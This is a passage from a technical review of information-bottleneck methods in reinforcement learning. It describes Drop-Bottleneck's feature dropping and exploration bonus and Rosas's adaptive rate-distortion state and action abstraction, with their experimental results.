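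The experiments did not vary the representation's width. Tao and colleagues warn that a very narrow representation can make the agent generalise too much. In a maze of four rooms, the agent's model sometimes treated the passages between rooms as walls, because two coordinates encode the agent's position but not its surroundings. Random actions eventually took the agent through the passages. A designer who follows this method needs to know in advance which quantities describe the environment, and designers rarely know this for camera images of a new task.

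### Dropping features during training

With Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, the designer sets only a maximum width, and training decides which features to keep. Each feature Xᵢ has its own drop probability pᵢ. With probability pᵢ the program replaces the feature with zero, and otherwise it passes the feature on, multiplied by a scaling factor that all features share. Each feature thus goes through an erasure channel, the model that also described the bandwidth bottleneck. A dropped feature reveals nothing and a kept one reveals everything, so the rate satisfies

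I(Z;X) ≤ Σ (1 − pᵢ) H(Xᵢ)

The method maximises I(Z;Y) minus β times the sum of the bits in each feature. This sum equals the rate if the features are independent and exceeds it if they overlap. For example, two exact copies of a 3-bit feature add 6 bits to the sum but together hold only 3. Dropping one copy would therefore reduce the penalty without losing information.

The entropies H(Xᵢ) are estimated, for example by sorting each feature's values into bins. Halving the bin width adds about 1 bit to every entropy, which has a similar effect to raising β, so a suitable β depends on the bin width. The penalty trains only the drop probabilities, while the prediction term trains the network that computes the features. Randomly keeping or dropping a feature has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

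After training, the program keeps every feature with a drop probability below 0.5 and discards the rest. This makes the code deterministic and gives it a definite width. Kim and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, starting from 1,024 features. The same results appear in the paper under β in one table and under the number of features in another, so they can be matched up:

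| β | Features kept |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 196 |
| 0.0003 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4 |

The classifier was at least 75 per cent accurate with 8 features and over 71 per cent accurate with 4. An ordinary Gaussian bottleneck kept all 1,024 coordinates at every β. β now determines the width, as in the Gaussian theorem of Chechik and colleagues, but a small width still does not imply a low rate, because four features without noise can easily carry the roughly 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,000 classes.

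For exploration, the method compresses the features of the next observation and uses the compressed current observation as the target Y. This favours features that help recognise which observations follow each other. A second network learns to predict whether two observations are neighbours in time. The agent earns a bonus for an observation that seems unlikely to be a neighbour of any it has already seen in the current episode.

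Kim and colleagues tested the bonus in two 3D maze environments, VizDoom and DMLab, with three kinds of noisy TV. The table shows the reward in the mazes with the sparsest rewards, averaged over the three kinds. The policy in every row is trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

| Exploration bonus | VizDoom | DMLab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 7.0 |
| ICM (prediction error) | 0.31 | 5.5 |
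| ECO (episodic curiosity) | 0.49 | 18.4 |
| Same bonus with a Gaussian bottleneck | 0.58 | 23.7 |
| Drop-Bottleneck | 0.93 | 28.3 |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison because it changes only the type of bottleneck. An oracle used as an upper limit on DMLab scored 35.7. The policy still received the noisy images, so the gain comes from a better bonus.

The designer still has to choose β, the bins and the starting width. Kim and colleagues started from 128 features instead of the network's usual 512 so that the agent could store them for every step of an episode. Training can discard some of these features, but it can't add more if 128 is too few.

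### Adding detail as the agent learns

Drop-Bottleneck keeps β fixed, while Rosas changes it during training. His agent starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it when more practice at that level would no longer help much. The rule comes from a theorem about the agent's value estimates. If V̂ is the estimate that the abstract problem gives for the original states, and V* the optimal value, then in every state

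|V̂ − V*| ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

The learning error is the largest change that one more update would make to the abstract values. The abstraction error measures how much a state's rewards and next states can differ from those of the states that stand in for it after encoding and decoding. The comparison can match an action in one state with a different action in another. For a walking robot, "move the free leg" means the right leg at one moment and the left leg at the next.

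Suppose γ is 0.95, so the bound is 20 times the sum of the errors, and the abstraction error is 0.04. Once the learning error has also fallen to 0.04, the bound is 1.6. Perfect learning would only reduce it to 0.8, so a finer abstraction is now more useful than further practice.

Rosas builds the abstractions with rate-distortion theory, using this objective:

minimise (average distance) + β[I(Z_S;S) + λI(Z_A;S,A|Z_S)]

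Z_S is the abstract state, Z_A is the abstract action, and λ sets the weight on information about actions relative to information about states. The distance combines the difference in immediate reward with the difference in where the actions lead. Rosas multiplies the distance by his β, so his β is the reciprocal of this one. The algorithm starts with a large β and solves the abstract problem. When the learning error has fallen to about the average distance, the algorithm lowers β and continues from the current solution. It stops when it reaches a chosen accuracy or runs out of computation or memory.

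Rosas tested this on three tasks small enough for a program to list every state-action pair. The table compares exact merging, which combines pairs only if they have equivalent rewards and futures, with the first abstraction that gave an optimal policy under the adaptive rule.

| Task | Pairs of state and action | Left after exact merging | Left with the adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
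| Taxi (picking up passengers) | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (finding a key) | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

The last column is an effective number, 2 to the power of the rate, not a count of codes. In Four Rooms, 32 per cent means about 9.0 bits instead of 10.7. The comparison also favours the adaptive rule, because exact merging preserves all the values while the adaptive abstraction only has to yield the right policy. The savings came mostly from states in Four Rooms, from actions in Taxi, and from both in DoorKey. In another test, the agent had to keep a ring of two to seven computers running. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to get 99 per cent of the best return.

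The designer still chooses the maximum numbers of abstract states and actions, the starting β, the schedule for lowering it, and λ, which was 1 in every experiment. The program also needs to estimate the distances between pairs, which is easiest when the rewards and transitions are known. The theorem uses the worst state, but the program compares the learning error with an average distance because the worst case takes a lot of computation. It could therefore allow a bad merger of states that the agent seldom visits. Rosas leaves agents that learn from samples to future work. In a neural network, the rule would set the bottleneck's rate, but the designer would still have to choose its width.
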